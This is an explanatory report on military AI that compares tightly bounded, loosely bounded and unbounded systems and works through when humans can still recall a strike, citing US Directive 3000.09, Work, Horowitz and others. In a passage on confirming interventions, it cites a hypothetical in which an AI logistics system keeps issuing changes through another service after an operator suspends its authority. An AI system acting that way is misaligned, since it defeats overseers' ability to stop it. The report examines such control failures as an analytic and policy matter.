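# Bounded and unbounded military AI systems and the human ability to call back an action

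## How a military strike is decided and where people can intervene

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) both in weapons and in the headquarters that direct them. In a weapon, software may steer a missile, pick out a vehicle in a camera image or fire a gun at an incoming rocket. In a headquarters, it sorts intelligence, proposes targets and drafts plans. These systems differ in their scope limits, which are the restrictions on targets, area, duration and actions that people set before a system acts. They also differ in whether they allow recall, which means stopping, diverting or disabling an action after it has begun and before it takes effect. A homing missile with no radio link to the aircraft that fired it may have narrow limits and no recall. An air defence battery in automatic mode may cover a wide area of sky, but an operator at the console can take back control.

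Weapons that find their own way to a target long predate modern AI. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, counts eight decades of such weapons since the Mk-24 "Fido" torpedo entered combat in May 1943. Fido was the first one the US mass-produced. Aircraft dropped it into the sea, and it used underwater microphones to home in on German submarines.

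### One strike, from detection to damage assessment

Work describes an engagement as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack on the intended target. Soldiers call this the "detect-to-engage" sequence or the kill chain. For targets that turn up during an operation, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. An Italian reservation printed in NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) gives a longer version, which puts exploit (collecting intelligence from the attack) between engage and assess.

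The following hypothetical strike goes through those steps. A mobile rocket launcher has been firing at a port, and a surveillance drone is circling over the district where the launcher is hidden.

People rule some things out before the drone takes off. A Joint Chiefs of Staff course guide divides planned targeting into six phases, starting with the commander's objectives. In the second phase, when the staff develop a target list, they can leave a whole category of object off it. They can also put the district's hospital on a no-strike list, which names places that forces are to leave alone for reasons of law or policy.

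The drone's infrared camera then finds a warm vehicle under some trees, and software draws a box around it on a screen. An analyst can dismiss the vehicle as a farm lorry, which ends the process. If she doesn't, the staff fix the target by establishing what and where it is. Italy's reservation puts positive identification at this step. An analyst who cannot tell whether the vehicle is a launcher or a crane can withhold identification, which also ends the process.

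A sensor operator tracks the launcher while others prepare the attack. If it drives under a bridge and three similar vehicles come out on the far side, a supervisor can call off the pursuit so that no one has to guess which one is the launcher.

The next step is approval by an officer with the authority to order the attack. The officer considers the identification, the proposed weapon, the buildings nearby and a lawyer's advice, and can approve the attack, refuse it or wait for the road to empty. A refusal at this step is probably based on more information than a refusal at any other step in the chain.

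A pilot who receives the order can still decline to release the weapon, for instance because a bus has pulled up beside the launcher. After release, an operator can steer the missile into an empty field only if enough of the flight remains and the missile has a data link, the radio or satellite connection that carries commands between operator and weapon. In the last phase, called terminal guidance, the missile steers by its own sensor. The point of no return is the moment after which no human command can change the outcome. A missile without a data link reaches that point at release.

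Afterwards the drone films the wreckage and analysts assess the damage. The commander can refuse a second missile. Nobody can take back the first.

So most of the chances to refuse a strike come early in the chain, when people have minutes or hours and can ask each other questions. After the weapon is released, there may be only one person, or no one, who can still stop the strike.

### Software that advises, weapons that apply force

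Software could be used at any step of the hypothetical strike, but it matters whether its output goes to a person or directly to the weapon. The box around the launcher is advice that has no effect until an analyst acts on it. The output of the missile's seeker moves the fins and leads to the use of force without anyone acting in between.

US policy draws its boundary in roughly this place. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems, so a targeting dashboard would normally fall outside it. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor whose office in the Pentagon rewrote the directive, gave the Maven Smart System as an example of such a dashboard in an interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*.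 Maven combines classified and open sources into one picture for senior commanders, and may offer them increasingly specific courses of action. Horowitz worries about these tools more than about drone swarms because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an algorithm more than its reliability warrants. A commander's power to refuse a proposal protects nobody if the commander accepts every one.

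*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the directive's test for an autonomous weapon concerns what a system can do. Software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and sets the time of a strike can therefore meet the test as well as a drone can. This seems right for software that launches weapons unaided, but less convincing for a tool whose proposals need an officer's approval, because the officer still selects the target. The paper describes software that launches weapons unaided as something that will come soon.

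Military systems also differ in whether their behaviour is automated or machine-learned. Automated behaviour follows rules that engineers wrote. The US Navy has deployed the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft, since 1980, and Horowitz classes such weapons as old-fashioned, rule-following AI. Machine-learned behaviour comes from training on examples. In the interview, Horowitz described a loitering munition, an armed drone that searches an area and destroys itself in the attack, with an image classifier trained on pictures of Russian tanks. It checks one image after another until it finds a match, then attacks. Engineers can read the gun's rules, but they have to infer the classifier's from tests, which may not cover cases such as a tank under an unfamiliar kind of netting.

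A weapon can be autonomous without using machine learning. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), a defence official says that not all autonomous weapon systems will have AI in them. Conversely, a missile whose seeker was trained with machine learning can still be pursuing the one aircraft that a pilot picked.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most public arguments about human control use three shorthand terms. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it. With a human *out of* the loop, a person can't approve or interrupt the attack in time. Work describes the first arrangement as one in which the weapon performs one task in the sequence, then waits for its user to act before it continues.

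Hardware alone does not determine which arrangement applies. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. But Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts a person in the loop. The Phalanx changes arrangement during a fight. A sailor normally controls it directly, but switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can follow.

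### The three US categories

The definitions in Directive 3000.09 start from target selection, which the Department of Defense defines as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. The directive does not use the loop terms. Its definitions date from January 2023, and the White House ordered an update in June 2026.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon system is intended, once activated, to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not tanks in general. An *autonomous* weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

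The 2012 version had "human operator" where the current one has "operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the meaning stayed the same.

Work offers a handy test based on the order of events. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a human chooses the target or target group and then activates the weapon. With an autonomous weapon, the human activates it first and the weapon does the choosing. Neither half of the test concerns what anyone can do afterwards, and once that is added as a separate column the categories look rather different:

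| US category | Who selects the target | Can an operator stop the attack after activation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | The definition does not require it | Radar-homing missile: no |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Yes, by definition | Patriot air defence in automatic mode: yes |
| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | The definition does not require it | Russia's V2U drone, as Ukrainian intelligence describes it: no |

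The missile in the first row comes from Horowitz's interview. A pilot believes that an enemy radar is a legitimate target and launches the missile, which flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. No one supervises or controls the missile after launch, and Horowitz adds that the radar might be on the roof of a school or hospital. The directive explicitly classifies such "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous. For those that lock on only after launch, it relies on crews following procedures to ensure, as far as possible, that the seeker detects only the selected targets when it turns on.

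The Patriot, an American air and missile defence system, is classed as autonomous because in its automatic mode it selects and engages targets by itself. A person can still stop it, because it can revert quickly to human control. Work calls this ability especially important when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

The definitions distinguish operator-supervised weapons from other autonomous weapons by whether an operator can intervene, and the directive's design rules cover ending engagements that go beyond what the commander intended. But the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons does not depend on whether anyone can stop an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes the categories as based mainly on the operator's role in selecting targets and deciding to engage them, not on how sophisticated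 the technology is.

The primer also pairs the categories with the loop terms: semi-autonomous with in the loop, supervised with on the loop, and autonomous with out of the loop. Just Security calls the first pairing rough. Under it, a radar-homing missile counts as "in the loop" because a person chose its target, but the missile doesn't fit Work's description of the term because it never pauses for human input. The pairing gives the same label to a drone that waits for an operator's consent before it dives and a missile that nobody can reach after launch.

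### Which stretch of the strike

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes a case in which a fighter fires a missile with AI-enabled targeting in a region where radio communication does not work. A commander has authorised the use of force, and an operator launches the missile, after which nobody can overrule it. The missile then turns on its seeker, searches for a target with a computer vision algorithm and flies at what it identifies.

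More than one human is in the loop between the commander's order and the launch, but none is between the launch and the impact. Horowitz leaves open whether the operator picked out a particular aircraft beforehand. That detail would determine the US category, but it would not change what anyone could do after the missile was launched.

Officials do not always make clear which of the two stretches they mean. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Horowitz had written a year earlier that the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the directive, and that his office left it out on purpose. The directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The official's statement is true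 if being in the loop means deciding to use a weapon, but false if it means keeping control of the weapon until impact, which some missiles that have been in service for decades do not allow.

Horowitz would drop the loop language and talk about human judgment instead. That would clear up some of the confusion, but a commander and an operator can exercise all the judgment the policy asks for before launch, so the phrase doesn't indicate whether anyone can recall the strike after that.

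Work accepts that consequence and defends it using the example of the CBU-105, a bomb that glides over a group of vehicles and releases 40 small warheads called skeets. Each skeet picks a vehicle and attacks it within seconds. Keeping a person in the loop for each skeet would take 40 operators. Work concludes that once a person has deliberately begun a lawful attack, the weapon may finish it without further oversight. In reply to people who want a way to deactivate the weapon at every step, he warns that such a rule could push commanders back to unguided bombs.

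The skeets are a good argument against that demand, at least for an attack that lasts seconds on vehicles a person has just picked out. They are much weaker support for leaving a drone alone while it searches for an hour over ground that nobody is watching. Work does not claim otherwise, since he lets the need for supervision vary with the time and area involved. He leaves it to commanders and context to determine how much time, how large an area and what kinds of target are acceptable. The disagreement over military AI is largely about these limits, which determine when a system may act without a person able to call it back.

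## What tightly bounded, loosely bounded and unbounded mean

Three labels describe how much freedom a commander gives a system, including how long it can act, over what area and against which targets. A system is *tightly bounded* when a person has fixed the particular target, or a very narrow set of targets, and the system acts briefly in a small area. A missile fired at one ship is an example. A system is *loosely bounded* when a person has fixed a class of target, an area and a period, and the system chooses within them. An example is a drone that searches a valley for an hour and attacks any tank it recognises. A system is *unbounded* when its task is so open-ended that nobody can list the possible outputs or their consequences in advance. A language model has an unbounded task when a staff officer asks it for ways to make an enemy brigade retreat.

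These are working definitions, not official categories, and no published scheme seems to use all three labels. Writers have used "bounded" and "unbounded" separately, to describe a group of targets, an area and a task. The Just Security article on the Pentagon's definitions calls a particular formation of tanks a "moderately bounded" example of a target group. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) refers to "vast unbounded areas" that a weapon might search. *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023) notes that the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne calls some aspects of war "less bounded" but that he later argues war itself is unbounded.

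Hunter and Bowen doubt that AI can make command decisions. They argue that machine learning generalises from past examples, whereas war requires abduction, or reasoning from incomplete evidence to a likely explanation. They think more data or computing power would not close that gap. Even if AI becomes good at planning, open-ended work will still be harder to check. Testers can count a tank recogniser's errors because they know what is in each image, but they have no agreed correct answer to compare a campaign plan with.

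### Two meanings of "bounded"

"Bounded" can mean that people have limited what a system may do, or that a person can still stop it. A homing missile without a data link is tightly bounded in the first sense, because its crew chose one target, but unbounded in the second, because nobody can stop it. From here on, this report uses "bounded" only in the first sense and calls the ability to stop an action "recall".

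The word "autonomous" causes similar confusion. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, observes that writers on autonomous weapons tend to use it to mean freedom from human influence and involvement. But a limit that a commander sets the day before and a veto in the last second are both human influence, and the word doesn't show which one is missing. The roboticist Hugh Durrant-Whyte told a UK parliamentary committee that there was effectively an autonomous torpedo in 1897. He meant that it ran by itself once its crew had released it, which a weapon can do within very narrow limits.

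Nathan Wood, lead author of *Stop Saying "AI"*, describes a common argument about "meaningful human control", a phrase often used in debates about regulating these weapons. According to this argument, a system lacks such control unless people take part in its decisions or at least oversee them. Someone who argues this way wants a person present when the decisions are made, and may not be satisfied with a limit on the system, however narrow.

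*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats limits on targets, time, space and the environment as a separate kind of control from human supervision, which includes the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon during an attack.

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "prior control", where people make the moral decision before the problem arises, from "realtime control", where they make it when the problem is in front of them. People who decide early have time to think but know less about the situation, while those who decide at the last moment may know everything relevant but have no time to use it. In most cases the paper favours combining the two, by settling as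 much as possible in advance and leaving room for late adjustments.

The table below applies both questions to five systems, including the Switchblade 600 (an American loitering munition) and Goalkeeper (a naval gun that does the same job as the Phalanx).

| System | How limited is it? | Can a person stop it once it has begun? |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile without a data link, fired at one chosen ship | Tightly | No |
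| Early Switchblade 600, flown at a target that an operator picked | Tightly | Yes, until the final dive or the loss of the link |
| Goalkeeper in autonomous mode | Loosely in targets, tightly in area, time and surroundings | Yes |
| V2U drone, as Ukrainian intelligence describes it | Loosely at best, since it selects its own targets | No |
| AI planning assistant whose proposals need an officer's approval | Unbounded | Yes, the officer can reject the proposal |

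The missile and the Switchblade have about equally narrow limits, but a Switchblade operator can call off the attack for most of the flight. The planning assistant has hardly any limits, and an officer can reject everything it produces.

None of the five is both unbounded and beyond recall. Wood and colleagues describe a capability that could come close, full mission autonomy, in which a commander gives the system a broad goal and it plans and carries out an attack. If it lost radio contact, nobody could stop it. Wood and colleagues report that the German company Helsing has let its Centaur software fly a Gripen-E fighter in air combat against a piloted Gripen, though with a human on board to supervise the test.

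As with the Phalanx, changing a setting can change the answers in the right-hand column. Ingvild Bode, who studies autonomous weapons at the University of Southern Denmark, said on a podcast by the defence intelligence company Janes that some modes may give a person only a time-limited veto. Bode also said that outsiders can't tell which mode a military is using.

US targeting doctrine may be moving towards the veto. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV in June 2026, a revision the Pentagon approved in April foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That phrase describes how people would supervise the AI, but not what it could attack, where, or for how long.

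### The five scope limits

Scope limits concern what people allow a weapon to do, and cover targets, area, time, actions and surroundings. SIPRI also mentions limits on how engineers build a weapon, such as excluding machine learning because engineers can't fully predict or explain its behaviour.

The limit on targets is clear when a crew fires a guided torpedo at a ship the crew has chosen. Van Diggelen and colleagues would not say that this torpedo makes a moral decision, because people made the decision before it left the mothership. They are less certain about a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature. The mine resembles the torpedo if the signature fits only one vessel, but if it fits every ship with the same engine, the mine is choosing from a class. They also describe an uncrewed boat with instructions to neutralise any contact that it classifies as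 a threat. Those instructions hardly limit its targets, because identifying a threat requires judgement. They find no clear boundary along this range and leave it to experts to judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its orders.

A commander can set a clear limit on area by drawing a box on a map and using a weapon that cannot attack outside it. The case is borderline if the target moves. A drone might lock on to a lorry inside the box and hit it two kilometres away, outside the box, in a street that nobody examined when they drew it. Even if the weapon stays inside the box, people don't know exactly where it will strike. SIPRI calls this "spatial distancing", because it puts distance between a person's decision and its effects.

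A time limit is most useful when it is short enough for the facts behind the commander's decision to stay true. A missile that flies for one minute has a clear time limit, and not much can change during the flight. A mine that switches itself off after thirty days also has a precise limit, but a ceasefire could begin on the tenth day. SIPRI notes that an autonomous weapon can use force hours, days, weeks or even months after it is activated.

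**Actions.** *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes a rule called "non-self-execution", under which a model's output cannot directly trigger force, coercion or anything of strategic consequence. This limit is clear because the software can recommend a strike but can't start one. An automatic alert is a borderline case. The American company Palantir claims that MetaConstellation, its platform for combining data from satellites, radars and other sensors, can notify users when conditions they have defined are met. A notification harms nobody by itself, but Wood and colleagues expect such notifications and recommendations to contribute heavily to strikes, and a duty officer told at three in the morning that a launcher is ready to move may treat the alert as an instruction.

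A limit on actions also helps to distinguish bounded from unbounded tasks. Software that ranks forty approved targets can only put those forty in order, although nobody can list all the consequences of attacking them in that order. Software that drafts a campaign plan has no fixed set of outputs.

Van Diggelen and colleagues give Goalkeeper as an example of a clear limit on where a weapon is used. Crews use its autonomous mode only in open water and against fast incoming missiles, where falling debris does less harm and targets are easy to identify. They suggest a similar rule for armed land robots, which armies could use on open battlefields but not in towns. A field with a road across it is a borderline case, because the road may be empty when staff approve an attack and full of refugees an hour later.

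A weapon's surroundings include friendly forces. Schraagen (2024), in *Bounded Autonomy*, notes that guns such as Goalkeeper also destroy friendly targets that match their criteria, so a captain needs to know who else is flying nearby. Surroundings also affect how well a system recognizes targets. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists misclassifying targets under unfamiliar conditions as one of the dangers of AI in weapons. Limiting a weapon to desert terrain, for example, therefore also limits it to conditions in which its software has worked before.

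Tightening one limit can partly make up for loosening another. Goalkeeper can attack anything that matches a profile, but only within a short distance of the ship and for a few seconds at a time. According to SIPRI, more distance in time and space generally makes the consequences harder to predict, although the type of weapon and the environment also matter. Anyone approving an attack needs to know all five limits, because a single label such as "loosely bounded" is only a convenient summary of them.

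### The tanks that scatter

Under the US definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group". The Pentagon's examples include a particular formation of tanks, flight of enemy aircraft or flotilla of vessels, but Just Security points out that the Pentagon doesn't make clear how narrow a group has to be.

In the article's example, aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack it. At this stage the attack is tightly bounded, since the commander has approved an attack on one group of vehicles in one place. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to look for cover. The drones can still find tanks in the area, but they may be unable to tell which ones belonged to the formation. It is then unclear whether the approval still covers each tank.

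One argument is that it does, because the commander approved an attack on those vehicles and a tank remains the same tank when it drives into a wood. This seems right if a reconnaissance drone has kept every tank in view since the sighting, because the staff can then connect each attack to a vehicle the commander meant.

Without that tracking, the swarm searches a certain area for anything that resembles a tank, which makes the attack loosely bounded. Under the US definitions, the swarm is now selecting targets as an autonomous weapon does, even though nobody has changed its software. Just Security says such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment, even if the drones stayed in the area they were sent to. If they then violated the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible.

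An enemy tank is normally a lawful target, whichever formation it came from, but the commander considered the danger to civilians around a formation in one place, not to a family in a farmhouse where one of the tanks is now hiding. The drones might also find a friendly tank, or one whose crew is trying to surrender.

Delay makes this much worse. Suppose the tanks can drive at 30 kilometres per hour. Two minutes after they scatter, each tank is within 1 kilometre of its starting point, so the drones have to search a circle of about 3 square kilometres. After 20 minutes, the radius is 10 kilometres and the circle covers about 314 square kilometres, a hundred times the area. A sensible order would therefore give the approval an expiry time or require a new approval if the formation breaks up. A new approval would help only if someone could still reach the drones, which depends on the conditions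 for recall.

### Estimating wrong matches

A larger search area contains more objects that a weapon could mistake for its target. A simple formula gives a rough idea of the effect:

expected wrong matches = density of look-alikes × area searched × false-match rate

Look-alikes are objects, such as tractors and lorries, that the software might mistake for a tank. The false-match rate is the share of them that it wrongly accepts as tanks. Suppose there are 4 look-alikes per square kilometre and the false-match rate is 5%. These numbers keep the arithmetic easy and are not measurements of any real weapon.

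With these inputs, a search of 0.5 square kilometres gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.1 expected wrong matches, or about one in every ten searches. A search of 50 square kilometres gives 4 × 50 × 0.05 = 10 expected wrong matches, although the software is equally accurate. To bring the larger search down to 0.1, engineers would have to cut the false-match rate from 5% to 0.05%. For the scattered tanks, the same inputs give about 0.6 wrong matches after two minutes and about 63 after twenty.

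A drone that destroys itself can attack only once, so a wrong match does not always lead to a wrong attack. Suppose the area contains one real tank, the software always recognises it, and the drone comes across the tank and the look-alikes in random order and attacks the first match. It would then hit the tank about 95% of the time in the small area and about 10% in the large one.

The formula assumes that the software examines each look-alike once, but a drone that circles for an hour might see the same tractor twenty times. If each look carried a separate 5% risk of error, there would be a 64% chance that the software wrongly accepted the tractor at least once. Real errors are probably less independent, since the software might wrongly accept a tractor with a long metal boom every time but never accept another tractor. The formula also assumes that look-alikes are evenly spread, although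 vehicles gather on roads and in villages, and an enemy can raise the density of look-alikes with decoys. It also gives the same weight to a burnt-out tank and a school bus, and leaves out real targets that the software misses.

Outsiders usually know very little about a particular weapon's false-match rate. Wood and colleagues discuss the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software was trained on more than 800,000 image frames, according to a description they quote. They calculate that this many frames would make 3.7 to 9.25 hours of video, and question whether that is enough for a weapon that destroys vehicles and probably kills the people inside. They accept that the developers probably chose the frames with care. Nobody can work out the missile's false-match rate from the number of training images.

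### How other classifications compare

Conn (2025) writes that weapons experts typically classify weapons by munition, delivery system or purpose, and that autonomy doesn't in itself create a new class. This is reasonable for weapons as objects, but none of the three methods would distinguish a drone with one assigned target from an identical drone with 50 square kilometres to search.

Wood and colleagues classify military AI by the job it does. They want critics to stop objecting to "AI" in general when an objection applies to only one kind of system. Their list includes:

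- decision support, which either processes intelligence or nominates targets;
- "last mile" autonomy, with which a weapon completes an attack within limits that people have set, or takes over if it loses contact with its operator;
- full mission autonomy;
- swarms;
- systems for maintenance, logistics and administration.

These categories only partly match the three labels. Last-mile autonomy is often tightly bounded, while full mission autonomy could be loosely bounded or unbounded, depending on how broad the goal is. Decision support covers the whole range, from software that labels vehicles in photographs to a language model that drafts plans. When last-mile autonomy serves as a backup for a lost link, the weapon begins to act alone just as its operator loses the ability to recall it.

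The paper leaves out the context in which armed forces use each system, to save space. It adds that whether a use is permissible usually depends far more on context and limits on use than on the system itself. Scope limits are one way to describe this missing context. An officer could use the taxonomy to identify what a system is and the five limits to describe what it may do on a particular day.

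Horowitz divides autonomous weapons by level into munitions, platforms such as aircraft and ships, and operational systems that plan or direct a larger military operation. Scope tends to widen from one level to the next, since a missile often has one target and a battle plan involves hundreds. But the Israeli Harpy, a munition, is loosely bounded because it searches an area for any enemy radar. An uncrewed aircraft sent to bomb one bridge is a platform with a tightly bounded task.

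The closest published term is Schraagen's "bounded autonomy". He borrows the idea from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that human rationality is bounded because people have to decide with simplified models of a world too complex for them. Schraagen argues that machines' capacity to act autonomously is likewise very limited compared with the variety of environments they would have to adapt to. He distinguishes "platform autonomy", a weapon's ability to select and engage targets, from "mission autonomy", which concerns what the weapon should do and within which constraints. People make the mission decisions, and these limit the weapon's platform autonomy.

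Schraagen considers every existing autonomous weapon bounded. He expects commanders to reject a weapon that could change its own rules without human intervention, because they could not predict what it would do. His argument is about weapons, but a planning assistant can have an open-ended task without controlling one.

Schraagen also disagrees with a distinction that Paul Scharre and Horowitz drew in 2015 between a person choosing a specific target and a weapon looking for a general class of targets. They considered this distinction critical because, without it, guided munitions that have existed for 75 years or more would count as autonomous weapons and the debate would be pointless. Schraagen replies that people program the target parameters in both cases. A loitering munition may engage a wider range of targets than a guided missile, but he sees this as a difference of degree.

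He is right that there is no sharp line, and "tightly" and "loosely" also describe degrees. But he acknowledges that general classes of target increase the risk of false positives, and in the calculation above the larger area alone multiplies the expected errors by a hundred. The people who set the parameters also differ in what they know, since a crew that picks out a ship has evidence about that ship, while an engineer who programs a drone to attack enemy radars has none about the radar it will find years later.

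## What it takes to call back an action

People set scope limits before an attack begins, using what they know at the time. Recall lets them act on what they learn afterwards, for example that the target vehicle is an ambulance. Whether they can do so depends on which commands the weapon accepts and how much time is left.

### Ways to stop or repair a mistake

*Refusing* means withholding approval or declining to release a weapon. It differs from a recall because the action has not yet begun. Refusing is the most dependable way to prevent a mistaken attack because it doesn't require the weapon to receive or carry out a command.

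Recall takes three forms. *Aborting* means breaking off an attack, as when an operator makes a loitering munition climb away from its target. *Diverting* means sending the weapon somewhere else. *Disabling* means making it harmless, for instance by switching off the fuze so that the warhead won't explode. People can still get hurt in all three cases, since a missile diverted into a field explodes there and a disabled one falls to the ground.

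*Correcting a record* means changing wrong information that people or software rely on, such as an entry in a target list. When a system's output is information, a correction can work like a recall, but only if it reaches everyone who has the original. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that software which labels contacts as friendly or hostile may lead people further down the chain to use force. If an analyst corrects a label after a gun crew has copied it, the crew may still fire based on the old label.

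*Compensating* comes after the harm. A government can pay to rebuild a house but cannot bring back the people killed in it. Reversibility, or whether anyone can undo an effect, therefore depends on what the weapon hit.

| Stage of the strike | What people can still do |
|---|---|
| Staff are preparing the target | Refuse, or correct the record |
| An officer has approved the attack but nobody has released the weapon | Refuse by withdrawing the approval, or correct the record |
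| The weapon is in flight with a working data link | Abort, divert or disable, if the weapon accepts such commands |
| The weapon is in flight and has lost its link for good | Nothing, although the weapon may follow instructions that people gave it for this case |
| The weapon has struck | Correct the record to prevent a second mistaken strike, and compensate |

Staff can correct the target list while the missile is in flight, but the correction does not affect the missile unless someone also sends it a command.

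### Four conditions and a deadline

A recall has four conditions. Someone has to notice the problem, someone with authority has to decide what to do, the command has to get through, and the weapon has to be able to comply. The first three take time, and together they have to fit into what is left:

notice time + decision time + transmission time ≤ time left before the point of no return

Notice time starts when the news first reaches a screen or a headset, which may be long after the event itself. The point of no return depends on the weapon's ability to comply. If a missile loses its link for good before it arrives, the point of no return is the moment it loses the link. If the link lasts until impact, the point of no return comes slightly before impact, because the missile needs time to turn. For example, a missile that flies at 265 metres per second and can turn at twice the acceleration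 of gravity would have to start turning about 7 seconds before impact to miss by 500 metres.

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about AI in defence, gives a similar sequence but adds the step of confirming that the intervention worked. In its hypothetical example, an operator suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments and the main screen acknowledges the order, but a second piece of software keeps issuing changes through another service. A missile operator has a simpler version of this problem. If no acknowledgement comes back, the missile may not have received the command or may have carried it out without replying, and the operator needs time to send it again.

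### A six-minute flight

The following example applies the inequality to surface-attack missiles. *Navigation in Weapon Systems* (2022), a UK government guide, lists a generic speed of about 265 metres per second and ranges of 20 to 150 kilometres for these weapons, which include the British Brimstone. The guide doesn't specify when they lose their links or how fast a headquarters responds, so the example assumes those values.

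| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 265 m/s | *Navigation in Weapon Systems* |
| Distance to the target | 100 km | Assumed, within the guide's range |
| Distance from the target when the link fails | 20 km | Assumed |
| Notice time | 40 s | Assumed |
| Decision time | 45 s | Assumed |
| Transmission time | 10 s | Assumed |

The flight takes 100,000 ÷ 265 = 377 seconds. The link fails 302 seconds after launch, when 20 kilometres, or 75 seconds, remain. Noticing, deciding and sending take 95 seconds in total, so news that arrives after the first 207 seconds, in the last 170 seconds (45%) of the flight, cannot change the outcome.

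Suppose the link to a missile fails 302 seconds after launch. If a drone shows a bus pulling up beside the target at 200 seconds, the staff's command reaches the missile at 295 seconds, 7 seconds before the link fails. If the bus pulls up at 215 seconds, the staff send the command at 300 seconds, but the link fails before it can arrive at 310. By the time the missile hits, the bus has been on the staff's screen for 162 seconds.

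The 45% is a share of the flight time, and it equals the chance that news comes too late only if news is equally likely to arrive at any moment. News of a ceasefire might come at any point, but pictures from a missile's camera get clearer as it approaches the target, so the most useful ones may well come after the deadline.

Better equipment and faster staff would help about equally. If the link lasted until 5 kilometres from the target, the share would fall from 45% to 30%, while halving the response time would cut it to 33%. Launch distance matters more, because the missile covers about 45 kilometres in 170 seconds. If a crew fired it from that distance or less, no news that arrived after launch could make any difference.

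The calculation also uses one fixed response time, although real ones vary. Eurasia Review warns that average response times can hide occasional delays that exceed a safety deadline. If the same staff took 180 seconds, perhaps because the officer with authority was on another call, news arriving in the last 68% of the flight would come too late to act on.

### The missile that can change its target

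A long flight leaves much more time to call back a weapon. The Tomahawk is an American cruise missile fired from ships and submarines at targets on land. In *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (2004), Mary Cummings, then an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how people would cope with a new version of the missile. She notes that earlier versions were fire-and-forget, so nobody could change their course after launch.

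The Block IV Tomahawk entered the fleet in 2004 with a two-way satellite link. According to NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, a page from the Navy's aviation procurement command, controllers can redirect the missile in flight to any of 15 pre-programmed alternative targets or to any GPS coordinates. The missile can also loiter over an area and send back pictures from its camera.

Raytheon (2015), the manufacturer, described a test of these functions. The destroyer USS Gridley launched a Tomahawk, which took a picture and sent it to fleet headquarters by satellite. The missile then circled until controllers in Bahrain gave it a new aim point on a Navy test range. The test is good evidence that a command can reach the missile and that the missile can carry it out. It is much weaker evidence that controllers would notice a problem and decide to act, since they presumably knew what to expect.

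NAVAIR lists redirection and loitering among the missile's capabilities, but not an abort or disarm command. Controllers could get much the same result by sending it to coordinates in the open sea, as long as it had enough fuel to get there. Loitering alone only postpones the decision, because the missile will eventually run out of fuel and come down.

The Navy seems to have wanted the link mainly to attack better targets. In *Navy Accepts Tactical Tomahawk to Fleet*, from the US military's media service DVIDS, the programme manager praises the flexibility it gives commanders and says the missile can wait for higher-value targets. Commanders can also use the link to hold back an attack, but only if someone is looking for reasons to do so.

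The U.S. Navy's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile* (2021) lists the missile's range as 1,600 kilometres. At 265 metres per second, a flight of that length takes about 100 minutes. Under the earlier assumptions about the link and the staff, the 170 seconds in which news comes too late would be less than 3% of the flight.

### How long people need to grasp a situation

The 40 seconds for noticing and 45 for deciding were assumptions, and there is little direct evidence to replace them with. Research on automated cars deals with a related problem, which is how much warning a driver needs when they have been reading and suddenly have to take over.

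Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, tested 34 people with driving licences. Each participant watched 24 animated clips, shown from the driver's seat of a car in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and showed four or six other cars. After each clip, participants had unlimited time to place the other cars on an overhead view of the road and mark each one as slower than their own car, faster or the same speed.

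The researchers split the participants into two groups. Both groups saw clips that ended at the same moment in the same traffic, but one group's clips started earlier. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of extra viewing time from the difficulty of a particular scene.

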